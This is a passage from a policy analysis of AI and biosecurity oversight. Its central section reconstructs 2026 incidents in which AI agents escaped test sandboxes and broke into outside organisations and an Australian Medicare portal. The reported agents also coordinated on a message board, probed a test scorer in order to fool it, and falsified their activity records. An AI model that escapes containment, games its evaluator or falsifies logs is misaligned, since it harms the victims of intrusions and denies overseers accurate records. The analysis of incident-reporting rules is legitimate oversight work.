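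Anthropic had an interest in describing the flaw as small, but the government didn't publish a case that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's, so it is difficult to say who was right. The suspension did not keep Anthropic's newest models from customers for long. By 1 September, the company had released a successor, Fable 5.1, 9to5Mac reported.

The episode shows that the executive branch can stop a release very quickly without a new law. The power also reaches models that a company uses only internally, if some of its staff are foreign. The state laws and the EU's AI Act are weak in this area. But export controls have serious gaps as a form of safety oversight. They don't require a developer to test its models or tell the public anything, and they don't cover an American who misuses a model in the United States. And because nobody published a standard that Fable 5 had failed, other developers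 couldn't learn from the case what they needed to fix.

The suspension may also have weakened the voluntary system. Anthropic says it had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before the release, and the government suspended the model anyway. That may have been the right decision if officials had learned something new. But developers considering whether to join the voluntary review from the June order will notice that cooperation didn't protect Anthropic.

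### The case for self-regulation

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the best defence of the Accord. It argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, and that companies and specialist auditors understand the technology better than a licensing agency would. Audits can find flaws in a company's procedures before anyone is hurt. If something goes wrong, the audit record helps a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. Cato considers the arrangement more than an honour system because the FTC can punish a company that breaks a public promise.

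The claim about expertise is largely right, and the EU's trouble staffing its AI Office supports it. The National Law Review adds that a requirement for effective controls and independent tests may age better than a rule about how to build a model. These points support letting companies choose how to control their models, but not whether to have an audit. Congress could require audits and leave the technical details to auditors, as Illinois has done.

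Cato's argument about the FTC is weaker, because the general wording that keeps a promise flexible also makes a deception case harder to prove. If a company promises "robust" controls, it can still adapt them, but it is hard for anyone to prove that it lied. The December deadlines help a little, because "hire an external auditor by 31 December" is a claim that can turn out to be false.

Cato itself objects that the Accord doesn't set out what the government may do to a company that falls short, or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. It worries that officials could impose sanctions of their own choosing, and cites the Fable 5 suspension and an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Although safety campaigners want the government to have more power over developers and Cato wants it to have less, both have reason to want those powers written down.

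Cato also asks what would happen if a new frontier developer declined to sign. A court might eventually treat the four layers as the standard of care for any responsible developer, but this could take years and would probably require somebody to be harmed first. In the meantime, the newcomer could spend less on controls and release its models sooner. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because its rivals hadn't made one, and a signatory losing customers to the newcomer could leave the Accord for the same reason.

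## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how outsiders learned of them

AI agents from at least four frontier developers broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026, mostly during the developers' own tests. An agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps, without a person approving each one. Nobody had told these agents to attack a real outside organisation.

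The break-ins are a useful test of oversight because the companies hadn't planned to announce them. As far as the public record shows, no regulator discovered any of them. The table counts days from the first break-in in each case.

| Case | First break-in | Developer found out | Victim told | Public told | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 | 9 or 10, though it already knew of the attack | 5 (by Hugging Face), 10 (by OpenAI) | The victim |
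| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | 54 at most | 83 | 97 | The developer |
| Anthropic and three organisations | April | 85–114 | 88–117 | 91–120 | The developer |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | In August | Apparently the developer |
| Google and three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | 93–152 | Unclear; Google confirmed it after a press report |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time, and it was still 18 June in the United States when that breach happened. The Anthropic and Google rows give ranges because only the month of the first break-in is known.

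### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well several models could hack with some of their usual safeguards off. During the test, agents that were supposed to work alone and offline got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of what outsiders know about the weeks before the attack comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

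- **Late May:** an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board. The staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- **5 July:** after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, closed some of the holes and then resumed testing. The people leading that response didn't understand what the message board meant.
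- **11 July:** the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face cut them off.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face told the public.
- **19 July:** another alert led OpenAI to investigate activity on its own systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face, the victim, responded to the attack before OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, that the company didn't know which model was behind it, and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's agents had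 used and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

The nine-day figure in the table makes OpenAI's response look faster than it was, because the count starts with the attack. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the day OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Besides affecting Hugging Face, the agents got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used accounts on other services. A day before its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

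### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the attack (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Their findings and OpenAI's own report both appeared on 26 August. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI said it had also been working with the security firm CrowdStrike since early in its response (OpenAI, 2026).

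METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, which it needed to analyse so much text.

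This unusually good access produced findings that OpenAI's first announcement lacked. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke in to get the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Some of the agents had also learned to falsify parts of their activity records, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts.

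The limits were considerable too:

- OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sightings in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.
- The reviewers agreed to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or how well OpenAI investigated and fixed it.
- They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or look through OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask for data.
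- They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and METR calls those agents often unreliable.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

The alert of 27 June fell within the review period, but OpenAI's response was out of scope, so the reviewers could not examine its decision to carry on testing. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The account of who missed which warning therefore comes largely from OpenAI. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's "organizational failures".

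METR also acknowledges that it needs good relations with developers and that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It says these concerns affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers can probably trust the review's findings about the agents, but the review was not an audit of OpenAI.

### The Medicare portal

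The Australian case did much less damage but went undisclosed for much longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the blocks on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read some non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack. It told nobody in Australia for at least 29 days after recording it. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

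The government was also slow, and was responsible for the last 14 of the 97 days before the public knew. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness and take the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. A ministerial aide had suggested telling the institute partly because "we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's head of cybersecurity also planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent.

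Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He set up a taskforce to review how the government handles such incidents and said a forensic investigation had begun, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Ministers said at the time that the agent's visits to three other government websites appeared normal. By early October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

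#### The parliamentary hearing

A joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Sam Altman declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who began by apologising. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) describes a separate Senate inquiry that had asked Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to appear a few days earlier.

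Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He said staff hadn't gone to ministers because they saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

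He also said that OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and that it was reviewing tests back to November 2025. The company now promises to tell affected parties immediately, even when it has only partial information. The change seems to be real, since OpenAI had already told the New South Wales government about a newer hack within 48 hours.

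The hearing produced an apology and some useful admissions, but no penalty. The Australian government was examining whether the hack had broken Australian law and considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The emails showing the government's own delays came out only on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

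### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during hacking exercises because a test environment that should have been offline was connected to the internet. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) dates the earliest break-in to April. After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs. It halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, found all three cases the next day and contacted the organisations on 27 July. It published on 30 July, while still trying to reach one of the organisations.

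Six days from discovery to publication is quick, but it is worrying that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed anything in the roughly three months before that, according to *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (O'Neill and Ghaffary). Anthropic admitted that it could have done more to review its logs and transcripts. It might have gone on missing the incidents if OpenAI had not disclosed the one involving Hugging Face.

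Anthropic calls the episode closer to an "operational failure" than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. That fairly describes how the break-ins started, but it doesn't fully account for the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that one target was probably real.

Far less is known about the other two developers. Meta said in August that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Neither Axios nor Mission Local gives a date for the break-in, so their readers can't tell how long Meta took to disclose it.

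Google's Gemini gained access to three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May, according to a brief mention in bzh.life's Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Google confirmed the incident in September, after a press report. The Ukrainian report calls it the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest break-in came a month before.

Journalists also exposed at least one OpenAI case. Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked the company to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Later that month OpenAI announced six more incidents and set itself deadlines of six business days for future cases that were ready to disclose and twelve for those that needed a little more investigation.

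### Did California require a report?

SB 53 was in force during all of these incidents. Three of the law's four grounds for reporting require injuries or catastrophic damage, and none of the five cases is known to have caused either, so only the fourth ground, which covers deception, could have applied.

| Case | Did the model deceive its developer to evade controls? | Was this outside a test designed to provoke deception? | Did it show materially increased catastrophic risk? | Reportable? |
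|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably | Yes | Disputed | Arguable |
| Medicare | No sign of it | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Anthropic | No sign of it | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Meta | No public evidence | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |
| Google | No public evidence | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |

The Medicare and Anthropic cases do not meet the first element. The agent in Australia got around the portal's blocks rather than OpenAI's controls, and Anthropic's models were working in an environment that Anthropic had described to them incorrectly.

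It is hard to say whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) go through each element of the reporting requirement and conclude that the attack was arguably not reportable, though they have some doubt about every element.

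In July it was unclear whether the agents had been deceptive, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report has since supplied much of the missing evidence. Agents falsified parts of their records and researched ways to make cheating look legitimate, because they expected the scorer to read those records. OpenAI could reply that these were small experiments aimed at a test score and that fooling a scorer isn't the same as evading the company's monitoring, but it is still hard to call the agents' conduct open.

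Sources disagree more sharply about the second element. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording supports Arnold and Llerena, who point out that the exclusion covers only a test designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, while OpenAI's measured hacking skill.

The last element is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena stress that the attack did limited financial damage and injured nobody, which puts it far below the statute's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. After saying this, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the risk hasn't materially increased. It could still argue that the increase falls short of catastrophe as the statute defines it, and a court might agree.

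On the evidence now available, the Hugging Face attack was arguably reportable, and Snow answered 16 days before METR published. If the law applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15 days to report ran out on 4 August. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that doesn't establish that it filed a report with the state.

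Lawmakers chose this narrow definition. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, one amendment to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress when he said so and had an obvious interest in being proved right. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That's reasonable, but as Arnold and Llerena point out, officials often can't tell whether an incident shows a serious new risk until they have the details that a report would contain.

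### Other reporting rules

New York's and Illinois' laws weren't yet in force, and they use the same definition. Ordinary data breach laws require the hacked organisation to report a breach, which doesn't help when the organisation hasn't noticed it.

Europe's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, comes closest to covering these events. If the Hugging Face attack counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's five-day reporting deadline fell on 25 July. Anthropic's would have fallen on 29 July, a day before it told the public. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, and the developers could argue that some of the models were for research only.

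The public doesn't know whether the companies reported anything to the AI Office. The Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, which suggests that it didn't have a full account of the incidents. The hijacked German website would be an obvious case to ask about.

### The companies' defence

The developers can say that they disclosed most of this without any law clearly forcing them to. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report that describes its own missed warnings, and gave critics transcripts that no statute required it to share. Anthropic searched for break-ins that nobody had accused it of. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it, so without OpenAI's disclosure the public might have waited much longer to find out.

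Openness has also brought legal scrutiny. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states told it to preserve documents. California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry followed. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't, which is a good reason to require all companies to report.

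The defence is a weak argument that voluntary disclosure is enough. OpenAI decided when to tell Australia, and by its own account it made a bad decision. It also chose what METR could examine. When a company discloses no incidents, outsiders can't tell whether it has had any. In July, KQED listed Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers that hadn't revealed any such incident, and cautioned that this didn't mean they had none. Both companies had confirmed one by the end of September, and Google's had already happened when KQED published its list.

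## DNA screening by industry standard and self-attestation

DNA synthesis companies have operated under voluntary commitments for much longer than AI developers have. Many of the largest have promised one another since 2009 to screen orders, and some have made a similar promise since 2024 to customers with federal grants, though no federal law required either promise.

### How a supplier screens an order

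*Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), from the federal health department (HHS), describes the process in detail. It is only advice, but the industry's own protocol is very similar. Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene from a regulated bacterium to develop a diagnostic test.

1. The supplier confirms who the customer is, as it should for every order, and checks the name against the government's lists of restricted foreign people and companies.
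2. Software compares the order with databases of known sequences. It takes each stretch of 200 DNA letters, along with the proteins those letters could encode, and finds the closest match. If that match belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order. Stretches that unregulated organisms also carry don't count, which avoids many false alarms.
3. A specialist follows up the flagged order by asking what the gene is for and looking for evidence that the laboratory does this kind of work, such as publications, a grant number or the name of its biosafety officer.
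4. The supplier decides. If doubts remain, HHS advises it to refuse the order and contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI office.
5. The supplier records the customer, the sequence, any matches, the follow-up and the reasons for its decision. HHS recommends keeping these records for at least three years, or for longer, such as eight years, if that isn't too burdensome. Eight years is also the time limit for prosecuting someone who illegally possesses a biological agent.

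The laboratory would very probably receive the gene it ordered. Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant, says in Gerhard's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* that flagged orders almost always turn out to be legitimate. She also says experts have no solid consensus on who counts as a legitimate customer, so two careful suppliers could reach different decisions about the same buyer.

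Benchtop synthesizers need a different approach, because customers make the DNA themselves after buying the machine. HHS asks manufacturers to vet buyers and build screening into the machine. DNA Script, which sells such machines, lets approved customers run them only with its own kits, so it keeps some control after delivery.

### What each step costs

| Step | What the supplier pays for |
|---|---|
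| Identity check | Staff time and access to customer data |
| Sequence screening | Computing and upkeep; at least two screening tools are free |
| Follow-up | A specialist's time, and a delay that may annoy the customer |
| Decision | The full price of any order it refuses |
| Record | Secure storage for confidential sequences, for years |

Follow-up is the expensive part of screening. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, a history by three RAND researchers, describes responses to HHS's 2020 request for comments. Suppliers and others said that screening had grown markedly as a share of the cost of making short DNA, because synthesis kept getting cheaper while expert staff remained expensive.

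Published figures for the cost per order are hard to find, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a supplier sells 1,000 genes at $100 each, its software flags ten of them, and each flagged order takes an hour of a specialist's time at $60. Follow-up then costs $600, which is only 60 cents per gene sold but 60% of the revenue from the ten flagged orders.

If real costs are at all like this, a supplier that skips screening can't undercut its rivals by much on ordinary orders. Its advantage is on orders that screening would flag, which it can ship immediately without questioning the customer or risking having to refuse the sale. A small supplier also avoids paying someone who can judge flagged sequences, a fixed cost that may matter more to it than the cost per order.

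### The International Gene Synthesis Consortium

Some suppliers began screening orders after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, but defined the virus so broadly that the law arguably covered the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers then also worried that filling an innocent order could make them accomplices to a serious felony.

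In 2006 *The Guardian* reported that it had bought a small fragment of smallpox DNA by post. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, partly to press for sensible regulation before anything bad happened. The group depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

The industry then argued over how much screening was enough. In 2009 a group of German suppliers was finishing a code that required human experts to examine matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper and faster system in which software would check orders against a fixed list without human review. Critics said it would be less effective than the screening many firms already did, and its backers withdrew it by September.

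In November 2009 both companies joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its protocol kept the human review. Members must screen every gene order and customer, decide whether to accept each flagged order, reject it or check the customer further, and keep records for eight years. Since 2017 the protocol has also restricted DNA from regulated pathogens to genuine government, university, nonprofit and industrial laboratories. The consortium must update its shared database of regulated pathogen sequences every year.

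The protocol is stricter than the federal advice in some respects, such as how long suppliers must keep records. But it binds only members, and a company that finds it too expensive doesn't have to join.

### Federal advice in 2010 and 2023

HHS issued its first guidance in October 2010. A government working group had preferred guidance to a law, partly because guidance would be easier to update as the science changed. The government then took 13 years to update it. Officials began a review in 2018, let it lapse and restarted it in 2020.

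The first version covered only double-stranded DNA and sequences from regulated organisms and toxins. Commenters had asked the government for a database of dangerous sequences, but HHS said nobody could yet define one objectively, so each supplier had to find or build its own database.

The 2023 version extends the advice to RNA and single-stranded DNA, and to resellers, research institutions and makers of benchtop synthesizers. It also recommends that suppliers start flagging harmful sequences from unregulated organisms as soon as practical and, within three years, examine stretches of 50 letters instead of 200. The Federal Register published the guidance on 13 October 2023, so the three years ended on 13 October 2026.

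### The 2024 framework

President Biden's executive order on AI turned this advice into a condition of research funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released the resulting framework in April 2024 and revised it in September (OSTP, 2024). From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that followed the framework.

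A supplier qualified by attesting that it followed the framework. Someone with the authority to speak for the company had to sign the attestation, provide a contact and renew the attestation by 1 January each year. The supplier also had to promise to tell customers if it stopped following the framework. It had to report suspicious orders and keep records for three years, but no outsider had to inspect its screening before it could attest.

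Biden's order was meant to address this problem. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to develop a way to stress-test suppliers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write technical specifications and methods for assessing compliance. Neither agency had produced this material when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the attestations remained in place without the tests meant to support them.

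### Did Trump rescind the framework?

Trump signed a new executive order on biological research on 5 May 2025, nine days after the buying condition was due to start. The RAND history, co-written by the HHS contact for the 2023 guidance, says that this order rescinded the framework.

The order's text doesn't support them. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) directs OSTP to "revise or replace" the framework within 90 days, so the new version was due on 3 August 2025. It doesn't withdraw the old version in the meantime. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the HHS office responsible for the guidance, likewise says that agencies "will revise or replace" the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes the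 order the same way. As late as October 2026, Ram treated the framework's next deadline as still in force.

The framework therefore most likely remained official policy until the White House replaced it on 5 November 2026, which NTI says was 15 months late. But it was weak during that time. Hopkins notes that the revocation of Biden's order had already put the framework's standing in doubt. Trump's order told agencies to make sure that researchers bought from suppliers that followed the "updated" framework, but no updated framework existed yet.

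A university laboratory buying DNA with a federal grant in January 2026 still had to choose a supplier that attested to the framework if the funding agency had written the 2024 condition into the grant's terms. Trump's order didn't remove that term. Without it, the laboratory had only HHS's 2023 advice, which nobody had withdrawn. Since 2022, state law has also required the California State University system to write purchasing guidance that favours suppliers with safeguards.

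The supplier had no general duty to screen the order. But it had to obey the rules on regulated pathogens and exports, which make it illegal to send certain sequences to unauthorised customers. If it belonged to the consortium, it had also agreed to follow the consortium's protocol. Its attestation was a promise, and it could withdraw that promise by telling its customers.

Few people at universities could have worked this out easily. Rutgers University's *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids* simply quoted the order's sentence about replacement to researchers. Some academics told RAND they thought the 2023 advice had lapsed as well.

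The confusion also affected the framework's stricter second stage. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, this stage was due on 13 October 2026 and would have required suppliers to make the two changes HHS recommended in 2023. It was in force for at most 23 days, if at all, before the new policy arrived.

### How many suppliers screen?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the suppliers that actually screen, so the available figures measure other things.

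A 2015 report by Carter and Friedman for the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that voluntary compliance with the 2010 guidance was pervasive. Hopkins made the general judgement, without giving a percentage, that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened while smaller ones were inconsistent. Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies for a survey published in 2024 and found that they took screening seriously but differed in how sensitive their methods were and how they monitored them. Kane and Parker blamed these differences on the lack of standardised oversight.

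NTI based its estimate of 80% of the world market on consortium members' share of sales, assuming that they keep their promise to screen. Independent tests have found screening incomplete, including among members, although the consortium has called one of those tests misleading.

A share of sales can also differ greatly from a share of companies. If 40 of 200 suppliers made 80% of sales and only those 40 screened, 80% of the market would be covered but 160 companies would still be selling unscreened DNA. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. These targets count companies, so NTI's figure doesn't show how close the industry is to either one.

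The best available figure for the funding condition's reach is the share of customers it covers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded organisations make up roughly three-quarters of American buyers of synthetic DNA. Hopkins estimates that American buyers make around 30–40% of purchases worldwide. If funded buyers order as much on average as other American buyers, the condition directly covered between 23% and 30% of world purchases.

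Its influence was probably wider, because a supplier that screens for federally funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. Foreign suppliers have also had reason to take part. China has no national screening policy, but two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, participate in the consortium and attest that they screen.

### The suppliers' case for binding rules

Jason Gammack runs the DNA supplier Ansa Biotechnologies and was one of the industry signatories of the June open letter. He argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible companies have agreed on how to behave but can't make anyone else comply, so they risk losing orders to firms that skip screening.

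He adds that AI will make the current methods less reliable, since they work best on sequences that resemble known threats. He wants future tools to predict what a sequence would do, and he wants objective standards for deciding which customers are legitimate. He also asks Congress for a single national rule with audits and real penalties, because state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

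Gammack gives no figures for lost sales and no example of a customer who left for a laxer rival, but the argument is hard to fault. The 2009 dispute showed that two of the industry's leaders were willing to drop human review because it was slow and expensive. A small company under pressure has more reason to drop it, and outsiders are less likely to notice. The government accepted much of the argument in November. According to NTI, the preamble to the government's new policy says that responsible firms have had to compete against those that skip safeguards.

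### Has voluntary screening worked well enough?

There is a serious case that voluntary screening has worked. Suppliers started screening before the government asked them to, and the largest ones built a protocol that was in some ways stricter than the official advice. Critics of the cheaper 2009 system defeated it within months without help from a regulator. The RAND history covers more than two decades and mentions no attack that used DNA from a supplier.

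Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University argued in 2010 that the federal guidance was cheap and adaptable and that countries could adopt it immediately. She thought the government should resist calls for stricter oversight, in part because an official database of dangerous sequences would be hard to keep current with the science. Others consider mandatory screening largely performative, since universities already supervise their laboratories. Carter said in 2024 that she no longer considered screening voluntary in the United States, because nearly every life sciences institution receives some federal money and suppliers can't afford to lose those customers.

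These are good reasons to think that most orders from ordinary scientists were checked in some way, but they are less reassuring about someone who wants to cause harm. Universities don't supervise buyers from outside. The absence of attacks is also weak evidence, because building a virus has required skills that few people have, and AI may spread those skills. Carter was right about the power of federal money, but the condition she relied on became uncertain within days of its starting date. Gronvall herself testified in 2021 for a Maryland bill that would have required suppliers to obtain state certification, but the bill failed.

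Voluntary screening has worked fairly well for companies with a reputation to protect, but it can't compel a company that doesn't care about its reputation to screen orders.

### Scoring the arrangement on the five tests

The system that existed until November 2026 probably reached most of the market, but its coverage was still inadequate. A supplier could avoid the protocol by staying out of the consortium, and could avoid the framework by selling only to customers without federal money.

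The system gets a weak partial pass on disclosure. Buyers could see which suppliers had attested, and the framework called for suppliers to report suspicious orders. But attestations didn't show how many orders a company had flagged or refused, or how well its screening software performed.

The framework fails most clearly on verification, because it relied on self-attestation alone. This also weakened the penalties, so the framework fails on consequence too. A supplier that stopped screening could lose its federally funded customers if it admitted this, which might well hurt, but it faced little risk if it kept quiet. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle treat a false attestation as deception, but only if someone discovered that it was false.

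DNA screening partly passes the test of being kept up to date, mostly because of industry. The consortium revised its protocol in 2017, 2020 and 2024. The government did not change its guidance from 2010 to 2023, and then missed its own deadline for replacing the framework.

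## The 2026 United States policy on buying synthetic DNA

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers vouched for their own screening. The new policy gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards for many industries, the job of testing whether the screening works.

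Like the framework, the policy is a condition of federal research money. NTI describes the policy's terms in detail and calls the system workable for federally funded science. It also wants Congress to pass a law covering everyone else, so it has some reason to stress the policy's gaps.

### One order, from purchase to record

Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant orders a viral gene 900 nucleotides (letters of DNA) long for vaccine research in November 2027.

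The laboratory has to buy from an "Adherent Supplier", the policy's name for a company with certification that it meets the conditions. Subrecipients, such as a hospital or small company that receives part of the university's grant, have to do the same.

The supplier must verify the customer and run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a NIST-verified screener. The screener compares each order with sequences of concern. NIST will maintain the list of those sequences and the algorithm for identifying them.

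Under the 2024 framework, suppliers chose their own screening tools. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) told them they could use a commercial service, open-source software or their own program, and should apply NIST's standards "where available". Two suppliers could therefore screen the same gene and reach different results without either breaking a rule.

If the gene matches a sequence of concern, the screener reports the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier meanwhile tries to find out whether the laboratory has a good reason to want the gene, and reports any concern it can't resolve. NIST will standardise the deadlines and procedures for these reports.

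The direct report to the FBI is an important change. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024) describes the earlier arrangement, in which a company set its own criteria for refusing orders and told the authorities about orders that looked illegitimate. A company that wanted the sale could decide that a doubtful order was legitimate and not report it. Under the new policy, the FBI should learn of the match anyway, although this protection will be weaker if NIST verifies screeners that suppliers run themselves.

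Nearly all flagged orders turn out to be legitimate, so the authorities may receive many reports about work such as vaccine projects. If federally funded laboratories placed a million orders a year and screeners flagged one in a hundred (both figures are invented), the authorities would receive 10,000 reports. NIST's procedures will need to help them identify the few that warrant concern.

Finally, the supplier keeps a record of the order for at least eight years. Investigators can check it if an engineered pathogen appears years later, but it won't stop a dangerous sequence from being delivered.

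As written, the policy passes the verification test because a supplier can no longer qualify on its word alone. NIST will "red-team" both screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous sequences past them, as an attacker would.

### Why 50 nucleotides?

Laboratories constantly order primers, pieces of around 20 nucleotides used to copy or detect DNA. Screening these would produce many false alarms, because a short piece of a pathogen will often match something harmless by chance. Only about a trillion sequences of 20 nucleotides are possible, and public databases hold far more than a trillion nucleotides of DNA. About 10^30 sequences of 50 nucleotides are possible, so at that length chance matches practically disappear, and the matches that remain mostly reflect real similarities between organisms.

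The threshold concerns the length of an order. How finely a screener must search a longer order is a separate and equally important question. The 2024 framework initially asked suppliers to compare stretches of 200 nucleotides. If a harmless gene contained 60 nucleotides from a toxin, every 200-nucleotide stretch that included them would also include 140 harmless ones, and the closest match might well be a harmless organism. If the screener searched stretches of 50 instead, eleven of them would contain only toxin sequence. NIST will have to specify in its algorithm how finely screeners must search under the new policy.

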